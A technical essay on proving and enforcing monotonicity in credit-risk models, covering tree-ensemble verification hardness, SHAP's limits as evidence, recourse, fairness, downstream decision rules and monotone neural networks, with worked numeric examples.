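*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that deciding whether a sum of trees gives a positive score for some input is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which the task is to set yes-or-no variables so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", is true.

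Each clause becomes a small tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, the trees' outputs sum to 13 if every clause is true and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. An input with a positive score is therefore a solution to the logic problem, so a fast method for finding such inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The theorem is about evading a classifier, but its argument extends to monotonicity with a small change. Each tree gets a yes-or-no input, "high debt", at the top. If the answer is no, the tree returns 0; if it is yes, the tree returns the negative of its old value. The trees' total is therefore 0 for anyone without high debt. With high debt, it is −13 if all the clauses are true and at least +1 otherwise. The predicted risk can fall as debt rises only if the logic problem has a solution.

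The leaf comparison is quick for a single tree but becomes difficult when trees are combined. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) found the same contrast across the nine explanation and verification tasks it considered, all of which were tractable for single decision trees and none for boosted trees. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports a similar hardness result for checking monotonicity in a common type of neural network.

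These results concern the worst case. A typical credit model may still be possible to check, and the results don't affect constrained models whose trees all pass the leaf comparison.

### What verifiers can handle

Many verifiers build on the encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues, which turns the trees into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold test has a variable that equals 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. A debt ratio below 30 percent is also below 45 percent, so the variable for the 30 percent test can't exceed the variable for the 45 percent test. Each leaf also has a variable showing whether the applicant reaches it, and exactly one leaf per tree must be active. The score is the sum of the active leaves' values.

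Checking monotonicity requires two copies of these variables, one for each applicant. The program requires all inputs except debt to be equal, the second applicant's debt to be higher, and the second applicant's score to be lower. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the model is monotone. Many integer-program solvers calculate with rounded numbers and allow small errors, so a strict proof needs exact arithmetic or a separate check. Kumar's solver used exact arithmetic.

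Other programs divide the problem when it gets too large. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) describes one that removes tree branches no allowed input can reach, then tries to solve what is left. If that takes too long, it splits the range of inputs and tries each part separately. The program proved that models trained on the simulated example in XGBoost's documentation were monotone.

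*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a program that maintains upper and lower bounds on the quantity it is optimizing, so it can give a useful answer even if it stops early. A validator could make that quantity the largest fall in log-odds as debt rises. If the upper bound reaches zero, the model is monotone in debt; if the lower bound rises above zero, there is a violation. If Veritas stops with bounds of 0 and 0.02, monotonicity remains undecided, but no applicant's log-odds can fall by more than 0.02. At a PD of 10 percent, that is a change of less than 0.2 percentage points, which a lender might accept.

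Recent work has focused on a related property called sensitivity. A model is sensitive to an input if changing that input alone can reverse a decision, with both predictions at least a chosen distance from 50 percent. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) built a verifier for this property in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a faster one, SViM, in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. On 1,290 queries about single inputs, each limited to one hour on one processor core, the 2025 verifier timed out 205 times and SViM never did. The largest models, some of them trained on the German credit data, had 800 trees with an average depth of 4 to 5.

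Sensitivity differs from monotonicity. A monotone model is sensitive to debt if enough debt turns an approval into a refusal, and a model can have small dips that never change a decision. The encoding is easy to adapt to test monotonicity, because both properties compare two copies of an applicant. The running times may not carry over, however, because SViM can discard pairs whose scores are too close together, but a search for any fall in score has to keep them.

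When every tree in a model has a single split, monotonicity is easy to check because each tree uses only one input. The validator can add up all the trees that use debt and see whether the resulting curve ever falls. Varshney and colleagues proved that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even for these models.

| Work | Task | Models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Prove monotonicity, one tree at a time | 100 trees, depth 5 | 0.6 seconds |
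| Kumar | Prove monotonicity of the whole model at once | 100 trees, depth 5 | 480 seconds |
| Varshney and colleagues | Decide whether one input can reverse a decision | 4 to 800 trees | Under an hour per query |

A counterexample may describe an impossible applicant, such as an 18-year-old with a 30-year-old account. It still disproves the claim that the model is monotone for all inputs, but the lender learns little from it about harm to real applicants. SViM can search for more realistic pairs by favouring common values of each input and ruling out regions with no data. With both methods on, its counterexamples were closer to the data than those of the plain search in more than 85 percent of comparisons. If this restricted search finds no counterexample, it proves monotonicity only in the regions searched.

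One counterexample also doesn't show how widespread the problem is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of regions of the input space in which changing chosen inputs can move the prediction by more than a set amount. Counting these regions is much harder than finding one case, and they tested models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Their count weights every region equally, including regions that contain no applicants. To find out how many people a fault affects, a lender is better off using the exact individual curves of its own applicants.

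### Repairing a model during training

A verifier can also be used during training. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) add one tree at a time and use a verifier to search the model for a counterexample. When it finds one, the training program adds a constraint that puts the two predictions in the right order and adjusts the model again. It repeats this until no counterexample remains, then adds the next tree. Any model the procedure returns has the required property, but it may fail to find one.

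One of their examples is a detector for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A site that runs more background tasks should get a higher suspicion score. The first version of the model gave a site with three tasks a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. The program then retrained the model with the added requirement that the site with three tasks score at least as high as the other.

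A lender that only needs monotonicity has little reason to use this method. Its models had only 4 to 10 trees, and the median training time ranged from 25 minutes to three days, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost. On data about spam accounts, XGBoost with its built-in constraints caught 86.7 percent of the spammers with 2.7 percent false alarms, while the repaired model caught 83.2 percent with 3.2 percent false alarms. Chen and colleagues also used their verifier to confirm that the constrained XGBoost models were monotone. Unlike the built-in constraints, their method can also enforce other properties, such as a limit on how much one easily changed input can affect the score.

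### SHAP as evidence

A lender might offer SHAP values as evidence that its model treats debt correctly. The weakness of this evidence is clear from two models that give an applicant identical contributions. The table shows their log-odds:

| | Good delinquency record | Bad delinquency record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, good utilization | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Model A, bad utilization | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Model B, good utilization | −3.0 | −0.1 |
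| Model B, bad utilization | −2.2 | −0.9 |

The applicant is bad on both inputs and the reference applicant is good on both. In Model A, utilization has no effect, so its Shapley value is 0 and delinquency accounts for the whole gap of 2.1. In Model B, bad utilization adds 0.8 when it comes first and subtracts 0.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is also 0 and delinquency again gets 2.1. The contributions therefore can't show which model the lender is using, even though paying down the cards would leave this applicant's PD at 28.9 percent in Model A and raise it to 47.5 percent in Model B.

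*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the gap and whose contributions for a sum of models are the sums of the contributions for each model. If the lender could have used any model from a sufficiently rich class, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the output responds to a change in an input. A monotonicity constraint makes the class smaller and excludes Model B. Effects of opposite signs can then no longer cancel out, so a contribution of zero means that utilization changed nothing in any of the comparisons used to calculate it.

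A model's builder can also deliberately mislead the explanation, because many of the artificial input combinations that explanation methods use are easy to recognize. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to artificial inputs, so the explanations showed mostly the harmless rule. (LIME, like SHAP, explains single predictions.) A lender has little reason to deceive its own validators this way, but a vendor might. The trick doesn't work against comparing leaves, which covers real and artificial inputs alike, but that comparison would not reveal discrimination by a monotone model.

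Another criticism is that Shapley values can mislead even when they are computed exactly and nobody is cheating. Kumar cites a proof by Huang and Marques-Silva, in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024), that SHAP can give irrelevant inputs a non-zero importance and relevant ones zero. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that, held at the applicant's values, guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are.

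Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a missed payment. Half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the other, so the lender refuses 75 percent. An applicant with a bankruptcy and no missed payments would be refused whatever the payment record, which is irrelevant in that sense. The population version of SHAP nevertheless assigns −0.125 to the payment record and +0.375 to the bankruptcy. These values add up to 0.25, the difference between the overall refusal rate of 0.75 and this applicant's refusal probability of 1.

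Defenders of SHAP can reply that −0.125 is correct under the Shapley definition, which divides a difference between predictions among the inputs. Learning only that an applicant has no missed payments lowers the chance of refusal from 75 to 50 percent, and the Shapley formula gives this drop a weight of one half. Exact Shapley values always satisfy that definition, but Huang and Marques-Silva's result shows that dividing up the difference is not the same as finding the inputs that settle a decision.

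I think the reply is right, and it also applies to one of Kumar's own examples.

Kumar's unconstrained model predicted sliding with 91 percent confidence at a site where the groundwater was 5.65 m deep, despite a rule against predicting sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 m. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four inputs, with a contribution of −0.12. This accurately described the model, since depth hardly affected its prediction at this site. But depth should have mattered more, and finding that error required comparing the prediction with the rule.

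Monotonicity also makes Huang and Marques-Silva's question easier to answer. To find out whether a bankruptcy alone guarantees a refusal, a lender would normally have to search all combinations of the other inputs. If the model is monotone in all of them, the lender can set each one to the allowed value most favourable to the applicant and run the model once. If the result is still a refusal, no other combination can change it.

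SHAP can sometimes disprove monotonicity. If an input is higher for the applicant than for a fixed reference, a negative baseline Shapley value proves that the model is not increasing in that input. A positive value does not prove that the model is increasing, because it is an average that may include negative effects. Even correct signs for every past applicant would not guarantee a correct sign for the next one.

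Monotonicity is a claim about all inputs, so proving it requires an argument that covers all inputs. The leaf comparison provides one, but it proves only monotonicity. Kumar's constrained XGBoost model provably never lowered the predicted risk as shaking increased, yet it still predicted sliding at a site with groundwater 5.014 m deep. Similarly, constraining predicted credit risk never to fall as missed payments increase does not guarantee that a lender will refuse someone who has missed ten payments, because the rest of the file may outweigh them.

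## What a monotone model can still get wrong

A proof of monotonicity compares two applications that differ in one input. Borrowers rarely change one input at a time, so a sensible step such as closing a repaid card can raise the predicted risk even though the model satisfies every constraint. The proof also does not show that the predictions are accurate or fair. It covers only the PD, and the lender's rules, reviewers and pricing formulas also affect the final decision.

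### Repaying and closing a card

Suppose a borrower has three credit cards:

| Card | Limit | Balance | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | $500 | 15 years |
| B | $4,000 | $2,000 | 3 years |
| C | $3,000 | $1,500 | 2 years |

The borrower repays card A and closes it. The lender's model has four inputs about cards, and for this borrower their effects simply add up:

| Input | Constraint | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
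|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total balance | Increasing | $4,000 | $3,500 | −0.05 |
| Utilization | Increasing | 27% | 50% | +0.40 |
| Age of oldest open card | Decreasing | 15 years | 3 years | +0.35 |
| Number of open cards | Decreasing | 3 | 2 | +0.10 |

If the log-odds were −2.40 before, they are now −1.60, and the PD has risen from 8.3 to 16.8 percent. A lender that rejects applicants with a PD above 10 percent would now turn this borrower down, even though every row satisfies its constraint.

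The PD rose because the borrower closed the card after repaying it. If the borrower had repaid the card and kept it open, the balance would have fallen to $3,500 and utilization to 23 percent, with the other two inputs unchanged, so the PD could not have risen. The constraints rule out a rise in PD only when an action moves each constrained input in the safer direction or leaves it unchanged, and does not change the unconstrained inputs.

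The rise may be accurate, if people who close old cards default more often. But the lender can't tell customers that paying off and closing a card will never hurt them. To find such cases before customers do, it can take a sample of raw credit records, apply common actions to them (repaying, closing a card, opening one, consolidating debts), recompute all the inputs and compare the PDs. It should also test paying a month late. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) points out that if longer arrears lead to a better score, customers with shorter arrears may want to delay payment.

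### From engineered inputs to raw data

Sometimes the guarantee does extend to the raw records. Let r be a raw figure, such as the balance on one card in one month, and let the model's inputs be g₁(r), g₂(r) and so on. If a rise in r can move each input only in the direction that its constraint treats as riskier, or leave it unchanged, then

f(g₁(r), g₂(r), …)

can't fall when r rises. Tan uses this argument for payment histories. A trailing average, a maximum and a count of months above some limit can only rise, or stay level, when one month's balance rises. A boosted model with increasing constraints on all three is therefore increasing in every monthly balance.

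A model can be monotone in a trend without being monotone in the values used to compute it. Suppose a borrower's utilization rose 20 points in six months, from 30 to 50 percent. If it had started at 45 percent, the rise would be only 5 points. A model constrained so that predicted risk never falls as the trend rises can then assign a lower risk to the borrower whose past utilization was higher. Tan excludes trends and balance changes for this reason.

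Tan also excludes the number of months since the last delinquency, which seems too strict. Another delinquency can only make the latest one more recent, so a decreasing constraint gives the right order. The exception is a borrower's first delinquency, if the lender records a clean history as a blank.

Tan prefers models that are monotone in every raw figure, because each stated reason then has a clear direction, but acknowledges that the excluded inputs have predictive value. A lender that keeps those inputs can list, for each raw figure, whether an increase raises or lowers each input. Where the directions conflict, as they did for total assets in the Polish data, the lender has to rely on scenario tests.

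### Reasons and advice

A true reason for a refusal may be useless as advice. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developed with a group of banks, gives the example of a past bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for years. The applicant can do nothing about it unless the record is wrong. A precise reason can also mislead. Someone who reads "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" might pay the mortgage first and fall behind on other loans, although serious arrears on those would probably hurt the score just as much.

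Algorithmic recourse is the problem of finding how a refused applicant could gain approval. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish it from counterfactual explanation, which describes a version of the application that would have succeeded. Applicants can see from that description what would have to change, but not how to change it. Working that out requires knowing how changing one input affects the others.

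Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a small example. A lender grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. This rule is monotone in both inputs. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 falls short by 0.5, so earning 0.5 more looks sufficient. But if spending rises by α for every extra unit of income, the applicant needs

0.5/(1 − α)

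more income. With α = 0.5 that is 1 unit, and with α = 0.8 it is 2.5. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

An action that improves the score may not make the borrower safer. Suppose an applicant clears their card debt with an informal loan from a relative. Utilization falls and so does the PD, but the applicant owes as much as before. The constraint governs only how the prediction responds to recorded utilization. The lender would need an experiment or a well-supported causal model to establish whether utilization causes default or only tends to accompany money trouble.

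A borrower's circumstances can also change between applications. Someone who follows the lender's advice for six months may lose overtime pay during that time. Plečko and colleagues compare a second application to a student retaking an exam with much the same ability but perhaps different stress and sleep. Their methods therefore use records of the same people before and after they act, where such records exist. A lender already has some of these records, because refused applicants reapply. It can check how many of those who improved the stated factor got a better score or an approval, and how the approved ones then repaid. People who reapply are probably more determined than average, so the results will look somewhat too good.

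### Accuracy and changing conditions

A model that gives every applicant a PD of 5 percent is monotone in every input. An accurate monotone model also stays monotone if someone adds 1 to all its log-odds, although its PDs are then too high. Monotonicity only limits the order of certain predictions, so a lender has to compare them with outcomes to learn whether they are right.

The lender also has to keep comparing predicted default rates with actual ones. FinRegLab warns that a score's performance can deteriorate quickly after job losses, a pandemic or a change in consumers' behaviour. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, applicants with a predicted PD of 10 percent will default at a rate of 18 percent. The model is still monotone and still ranks people correctly. One recalibration for all applicants would fix this, but if the effect of an input has changed, the lender has to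 retrain the model. Defaults take a year or more to appear, so early arrears are a faster signal. According to FinRegLab, a sudden shift in the mix of refusal reasons can also be an early signal.

Data that contradict a constraint may be misleading. In *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, Chen and Ye (2022) note that observed default does not always rise with the number of delinquencies, and suggest two explanations: lenders sell overdue accounts to collection agencies, which press hard for payment, and people with a record of default struggle to get credit, so few of them appear in the sample. Chen and Ye conclude that a constrained model would assess such borrowers more accurately.

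If borrowers with many delinquencies default less often than those with fewer, whether a monotone model overestimates their risk depends on why their default rate is lower. If the few who got loans were unusually safe, a model that copies their record will underestimate the risk of ordinary applicants with the same delinquencies. But if collection agencies recover the money, and the lender will keep using them, the lower default rate is real and the constrained model overestimates it. Held-back loans can't distinguish the two cases, because the same approvals and collections shaped them, so the lender has to look at how it approved and collected those loans.

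### Flat stretches

Because a boosted model's output is flat between thresholds, an applicant can improve the stated factor and gain nothing.

Interactions can make a flat stretch much longer, as in this monotone variant of the two-input model (the figures are log-odds):

| | Good delinquency record | Bad delinquency record |
|---|---|---|
| Good utilization | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Bad utilization | −2.2 | −0.9 |

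The applicant is bad on both inputs, and the reference is good on both. Utilization contributes 0.8 when it is added before delinquency and 0 when it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.4, against 1.7 for delinquency. The refusal notice may list utilization as the second reason, with the correct direction, but the PD stays at 28.9 percent if this applicant pays off every card.

A tree model's predictions also stop changing beyond the range of its training data. If no borrower in the data had a debt-to-income ratio above 60 percent, the model's highest threshold for that ratio is below 60, and it gives the same PD at 65 and at 150 percent. In Tan's simulations, boosted trees with few engineered inputs stopped ranking borrowers when inputs moved beyond the training range, while a network whose output always rises with its inputs kept ranking them. A lender can flag applicants for manual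 review if their values exceed the highest threshold.

For flat stretches within the normal range, the lender can compute, for each stated reason, the smallest improvement that lowers the PD and the smallest that leads to approval. Monotonicity makes this quick, because once an improvement is enough for approval, so is any larger one. If even the best possible value changes nothing, the lender can still give the reason but shouldn't present it as a way to get approved. Adding a small upward slope to the log-odds would remove the flat stretches, but a drop in PD from 28.9 to 28.8 percent wouldn't help the applicant.

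### Monotonicity as a condition of fairness

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) argues that some inputs may count in a person's favour but should never count against them. On the Taiwanese credit card data, the paper's unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. It was fitting noise, since only 122 training cases were three or more months overdue. A constraint prevented this. The constraint also holds for every applicant, which is an advantage over most statistical measures of fairness, since an approval gap measured on last year's applicants may differ this year.

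The constraints may have reduced accuracy by a meaningful amount in this experiment. With six constraints and all 24 inputs, test accuracy fell from 82.0 to 80.9 percent. Wang and Gupta attribute this to the randomness of the sample, but the drop means about 70 more errors in 6,000 cases, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

Chen and Ye go further and treat monotonicity as what fairness means in credit scoring. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) keeps the two apart: it sets the signs of the coefficients for monotonicity, and separately caps the difference between two groups' score distributions. The separation is sensible, because a model can treat a group favourably in every individual comparison and still refuse more of its members. In this made-up case, the model favours older applicants at each level of income:

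| | Under 62 | 62 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, higher income | 80% | 85% |
| Approval rate, lower income | 30% | 35% |
| Share with higher income | 80% | 30% |
| Approval rate, all | 70% | 50% |

This is Simpson's paradox, and Wang and Gupta acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent it. They prove a limit on how bad it can get. If f(x, z) is a score that never falls as z rises, and group j has a lower z than group k, then

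E[f | j] ≤ C · E[f | k]

where C is the largest ratio between the two groups' densities at any value of the other inputs. Here C is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so the approval rate of younger applicants can be at most 2.7 times 50 percent. That is 133 percent, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes useful only when the two groups have similar files.

Lenders leave most protected characteristics out of the model, but other inputs can carry the same information. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression without sensitive attributes had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized group, meaning that the group received favourable decisions at two-thirds of the comparison group's rate. A more accurate neural network had a ratio of 0.58. A logistic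 regression is monotone in every input that enters it directly, so monotonicity does little to prevent such gaps.

There seems to be no published comparison of approval gaps for the same credit model with and without monotonicity constraints. *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* reports gaps in predicted loan pricing for a monotone boosted model on American mortgage data, but not for the unconstrained boosted model. The monotone model predicted the favourable outcome, a loan without an unusually high price, for Black borrowers at 0.78 times the rate for white borrowers, and for women at 0.95 times the rate for men.

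Wang and Gupta report results with and without constraints for a model that ranks school projects for donors. Two constraints, one of which favoured poorer schools, cut the largest gap against a poorer group from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. The poverty constraint acted directly on the variable that defined the groups. In a credit model, constraining debt or late payments could widen or narrow a gap between groups, depending on which group benefited where the unconstrained model's predicted risk fell as either rose.

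A lender therefore has to measure the gaps, which it can do using the two models it has already trained to measure the loss of accuracy. If the gap is large, reweighing may help by giving training cases different weights to offset the association between group and outcome. In Alcarva's data, reweighing raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. It should work with monotonicity constraints too, because their guarantee doesn't depend on the training data. In a 2023 study, FinRegLab found that lenders in the United States have hesitated to use some of these methods because the methods rely on data about protected characteristics. It also found that automated searches through many alternative models produced options with smaller disparities and better accuracy than dropping or adjusting single inputs did. A lender can impose the same monotonicity constraints on every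 candidate in such a search.

A monotone model can also require larger changes from refused applicants in one group than in another, even when it approves both groups at the same rate. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures the smallest weighted change that would get each refused applicant approved. In its mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model passed standard parity tests. Adding a penalty for this gap during training cut it by more than half and left expected losses roughly stable. A version that also modelled how changing one input affects others cut the gap by more than 90 percent but raised losses. Monotonicity doesn't prevent the gap, because it guarantees only that an improvement never hurts the applicant. The calculation that finds flat stretches also gives the change in each stated factor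 needed for approval, so the lender can compare the average change by group.

### From the PD to the decision

FinRegLab cautions against testing a scoring model in isolation, because lenders also apply policy rules and human judgment. Each later step can preserve the model's order or reverse it:

| Step | Preserves the order if | Can reverse it if |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | One increasing curve applies to everyone | The curve depends on a constrained input |
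| Separate models for segments | No constrained input determines the segment | A first missed payment moves the applicant to a more lenient model |
| Automatic refusals | The rule refuses the riskier side, such as debt ratios above 45% | The rule refuses the safer side, such as people who don't use their cards |
| Manual review | The reviewer never prefers the worse of two otherwise identical files | Different reviewers apply different standards |
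| Pricing | The rate depends only on the PD and rises with it | The rate or the decision also depends on expected revenue |

Suppose two applicants are identical except that their debt ratios are 44 and 46 percent, and the model gives them PDs of 10.0 and 10.5 percent. The lender then finds it has underestimated defaults among people at or below 45 percent, and multiplies their odds by 1.3. The first applicant's PD rises to 12.6 percent while the second's stays at 10.5, so the applicant with less debt now has the higher PD. Using separate recalibration curves for separate regions would not cause this reversal, because two applicants who differ only in debt are in the same region. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, pools neighbouring scores, which adds flat stretches where different scores get the same PD.

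A lender that decides on expected profit can refuse an applicant at low utilization and approve the same applicant at high utilization, even if its PD model is monotone in utilization. For example, a card issuer might lose $3,000 on each default. At a utilization of 10 percent, an applicant has a PD of 2 percent and would bring in $40 of interest, so the expected result is 40 − 60, a loss of $20. At 60 percent, the PD is 4 percent and the interest is $200, so the expected result is 200 − 120, a profit of $80. The issuer therefore approves the riskier version of the applicant and refuses the safer one. This may be a sound business decision, but "utilization too high" would be a false reason for the refusal.

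The lender can look for reversals by running pairs of applications that differ in one constrained input through the whole automated system and comparing the decisions, interest rates and credit limits. A complete check may be possible if the rules are fixed and have only a few thresholds. Reviewers' decisions are harder to test because the lender can't rerun them, but it can search past reviews for similar files where only the applicant with more debt or more missed payments got the loan, and ask the reviewers to explain the difference.

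## Other constraints and other kinds of model

Lenders can build properties other than monotonicity into a credit model, such as a limit on which inputs interact or a rule that a longer payment delay counts for more than a shorter one. Researchers have found several ways to make neural networks provably monotone, and physicists at CERN use one of them to choose which particle collisions to record. Image classifiers and language models are much harder to constrain, partly because no direction of change in a pixel or word always means more risk.

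### Limits on interactions

Two inputs interact if the effect of one on the log-odds depends on the value of the other. In the earlier example with utilization and delinquency, bad utilization adds 0.8 for an applicant with a good delinquency record but 0.6 for one with a bad record. A lender can forbid this. One XGBoost setting lists the groups of inputs that may appear together on a branch, which gives the model the form

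f(x) = Σ_G f_G(x_G)

where x_G stands for the inputs in group G. If no group contains both utilization and delinquency, bad utilization adds the same amount whatever the delinquency record. Hu and colleagues warn that XGBoost's documentation of this setting is misleading, so a lender should look through the finished trees to see which inputs share a branch.

If the lender allows no interactions at all, the model is additive:

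f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

Boosting produces an additive model when every tree has a single split, and an analyst can read the model's curves much as they would read the rows of a scorecard.

Dropping every interaction can reduce accuracy, so a common compromise keeps a few pairs. Hu and colleagues call the result a GAMI model (a generalized additive model with interactions) and build a monotone one in four steps:

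1. Fit an additive model, and use its remaining errors to find the pairs of inputs that interact most.
2. Train XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, allowing only those pairs to interact.
3. Go through the leaves and add each value to the curve or surface for the inputs on that leaf's branch.
4. If part of a surface depends on only one input, move it to that input's curve.

Because of the fourth step, the surfaces of a monotone model can fall in places. Suppose the four combinations of utilization and delinquency are equally common. The utilization curve rises by 0.7 as utilization goes from good to bad. Over the same change, the remaining surface rises by 0.1 for applicants with a good delinquency record and falls by 0.1 for those with a bad one. Adding the two gives the model's actual increases of 0.8 and 0.6, so an analyst can't judge the direction of utilization's effect from the surface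 alone.

Allowing only pairs also makes monotonicity easy to check, even in a model trained without constraints. When debt crosses a threshold t, the smallest possible change in the log-odds is

Δf_debt(t) + Σ_k min_{x_k} Δf_{debt,k}(t, x_k)

because each other input appears in only one term and can take its worst value independently. The model is increasing in debt if and only if this sum is never negative. With three-way interactions, one input can appear in several terms, and the validator is back to searching combinations.

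In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the monotone GAMI model ranked cases about as well as the explainable boosting machine, a popular GAMI method that does not enforce monotonicity. The AUCs were 0.670 and 0.668 respectively in one test and 0.725 for both in another. Each test was a single run on data whose true relationships were monotone, so the constraint was unlikely to worsen the ranking much.

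### Pairwise monotonicity

An ordinary constraint acts on one input at a time, so it can't require a payment more than 60 days late to count for more than one that is 30 to 59 days late. Chen and Ye proposed a rule for such pairs, and *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of it. Let a be the more serious input, b the less serious one and z all the others. The rule is

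f(a, b + c, z) ≤ f(a + c, b, z) for every c > 0.

The strong version requires this for all a and b, the weak version only where a = b.

The strong version suits degrees of lateness. In an example from the second paper, the true PDs are:

| | No payments 30–59 days late | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None over 60 days late | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| One over 60 days late | 30% | 35% | |
| Two over 60 days late | 40% | | |

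Suppose the training data contain nobody with one payment of each kind. A model that adds the two effects can fit the other five cells exactly, but it predicts 30 + 20 = 50 percent for the missing cell. A borrower in that cell could then lower their PD to 40 percent by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days.

The paper also proves that a smooth additive model can rarely satisfy the strong version. If the curve for serious delays levels off anywhere, the curve for shorter delays must be flat everywhere. Since each further delay usually matters less than the one before, the paper recommends modelling the two inputs jointly.

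The recoding suggested earlier for late payments is a simpler solution. Let s = a + b be the number of payments at least 30 days late. When a shorter delay turns into a longer one, s stays the same and a rises by one. The strong rule is therefore an ordinary increasing constraint on a with s held fixed, which any of the boosting libraries can enforce. An additive model with these two inputs also fits the five known cells if one late payment adds 20 points, two add 30, and having at least one payment over 60 days late adds 10. It predicts 40 percent for the missing cell, the same as for two serious delays, so the borrower gains nothing by waiting.

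The weak version is appropriate for comparing recent events with old ones. For someone with no other credit inquiries, a recent inquiry should raise the predicted risk at least as much as an old one. But Chen and Ye see no clear order between five recent inquiries and a mix of two recent and three old ones, because the fifth recent inquiry may add little risk and the mixed pattern may carry a risk of its own. The later paper treats recent and old missed payments in the same way. Recoding the recent and old counts as "recent" and "total" would impose the strong version, which these arguments don't support.

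In an additive model, the weak version requires the curve for recent events to be at least as steep as the curve for old ones at every count. XGBoost's monotonicity setting takes only one direction per input, so it can't express this. Chen and Ye use small neural networks for the curves and add a penalty for violations to the training loss. They increase the penalty until they find no violations at evenly spaced points. They treat this check as exact, though a violation could lie between two points.

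### Penalties and proofs for neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, called the activation. During training, the program adjusts the weights, and it can add a penalty wherever the output slopes in the wrong direction. The penalty alone does not guarantee monotonicity, because it covers only the points where the program measures the slope, and training may leave a small violation if that improves the fit. The guarantee can come from a separate proof that the trained network is monotone.

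Equifax's NeuroDecision, its constrained neural network, works this way. Equifax applied for a patent in March 2015 and has used the method in products since 2018, according to White, Boardman and colleagues, in *Integrating statistical rigor and domain expertise with Responsible AI*. A later patent application, by Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-Learning Techniques for Monotonic Neural Networks*, describes the rule. A path runs from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. For an increasing constraint, the product of the weights along every path must be at least zero:

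min w_ij w_jk w_k ≥ 0

In a neural network, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, multiplied by the slopes of the activation functions along it. Those slopes are never negative, so if no path has a negative product of weights, the output can't fall when the input rises.

Because a minimum is awkward to optimize, Turner and colleagues replace it in training with a smooth penalty,

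(1/C) log Σ exp(−C · w_ij w_jk w_k)

which approaches the negative of the smallest product when C is large. If training leaves a negative path, the program increases the weight of the penalty and tries again. If the fit is too poor, it reduces that weight. It accepts the network only when the fit is good enough and no path is negative. A validator can repeat the final check from the weights alone. With 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, this means checking 3,000 products.

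Equifax's slides *Explainable AI in Practice* show how the company prepares British credit data for this method. Default rates are lowest at around 10 percent card utilization, so Equifax replaces utilization u with two inputs, min(u, 10) and max(u, 10). Predicted risk can only fall as the first input rises and only rise as the second rises, which gives a U-shaped curve that is lowest at 10 percent. A lender could use the same two inputs in a boosted model. On later applications, NeuroDecision's Gini was 0.7 points higher than the existing scorecard's for prime borrowers and 2.4 points lower for subprime borrowers, a result Equifax thinks may be unreliable.

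The ban on negative paths also excludes some monotone networks. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function

2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

has a negative path, but it never falls: for positive x, its slope is 2 up to x = 1 and 1 after that. To allow such cases, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, check the slope directly. They train with a penalty measured at 1,024 random points at a time, then use an integer program to find the smallest slope anywhere in the input range. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so it needs one yes-or-no variable, as a threshold does in the encoding of tree models. If the smallest slope is negative, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and retrain. One network that passed had 42,972 negative paths out of 100,000.

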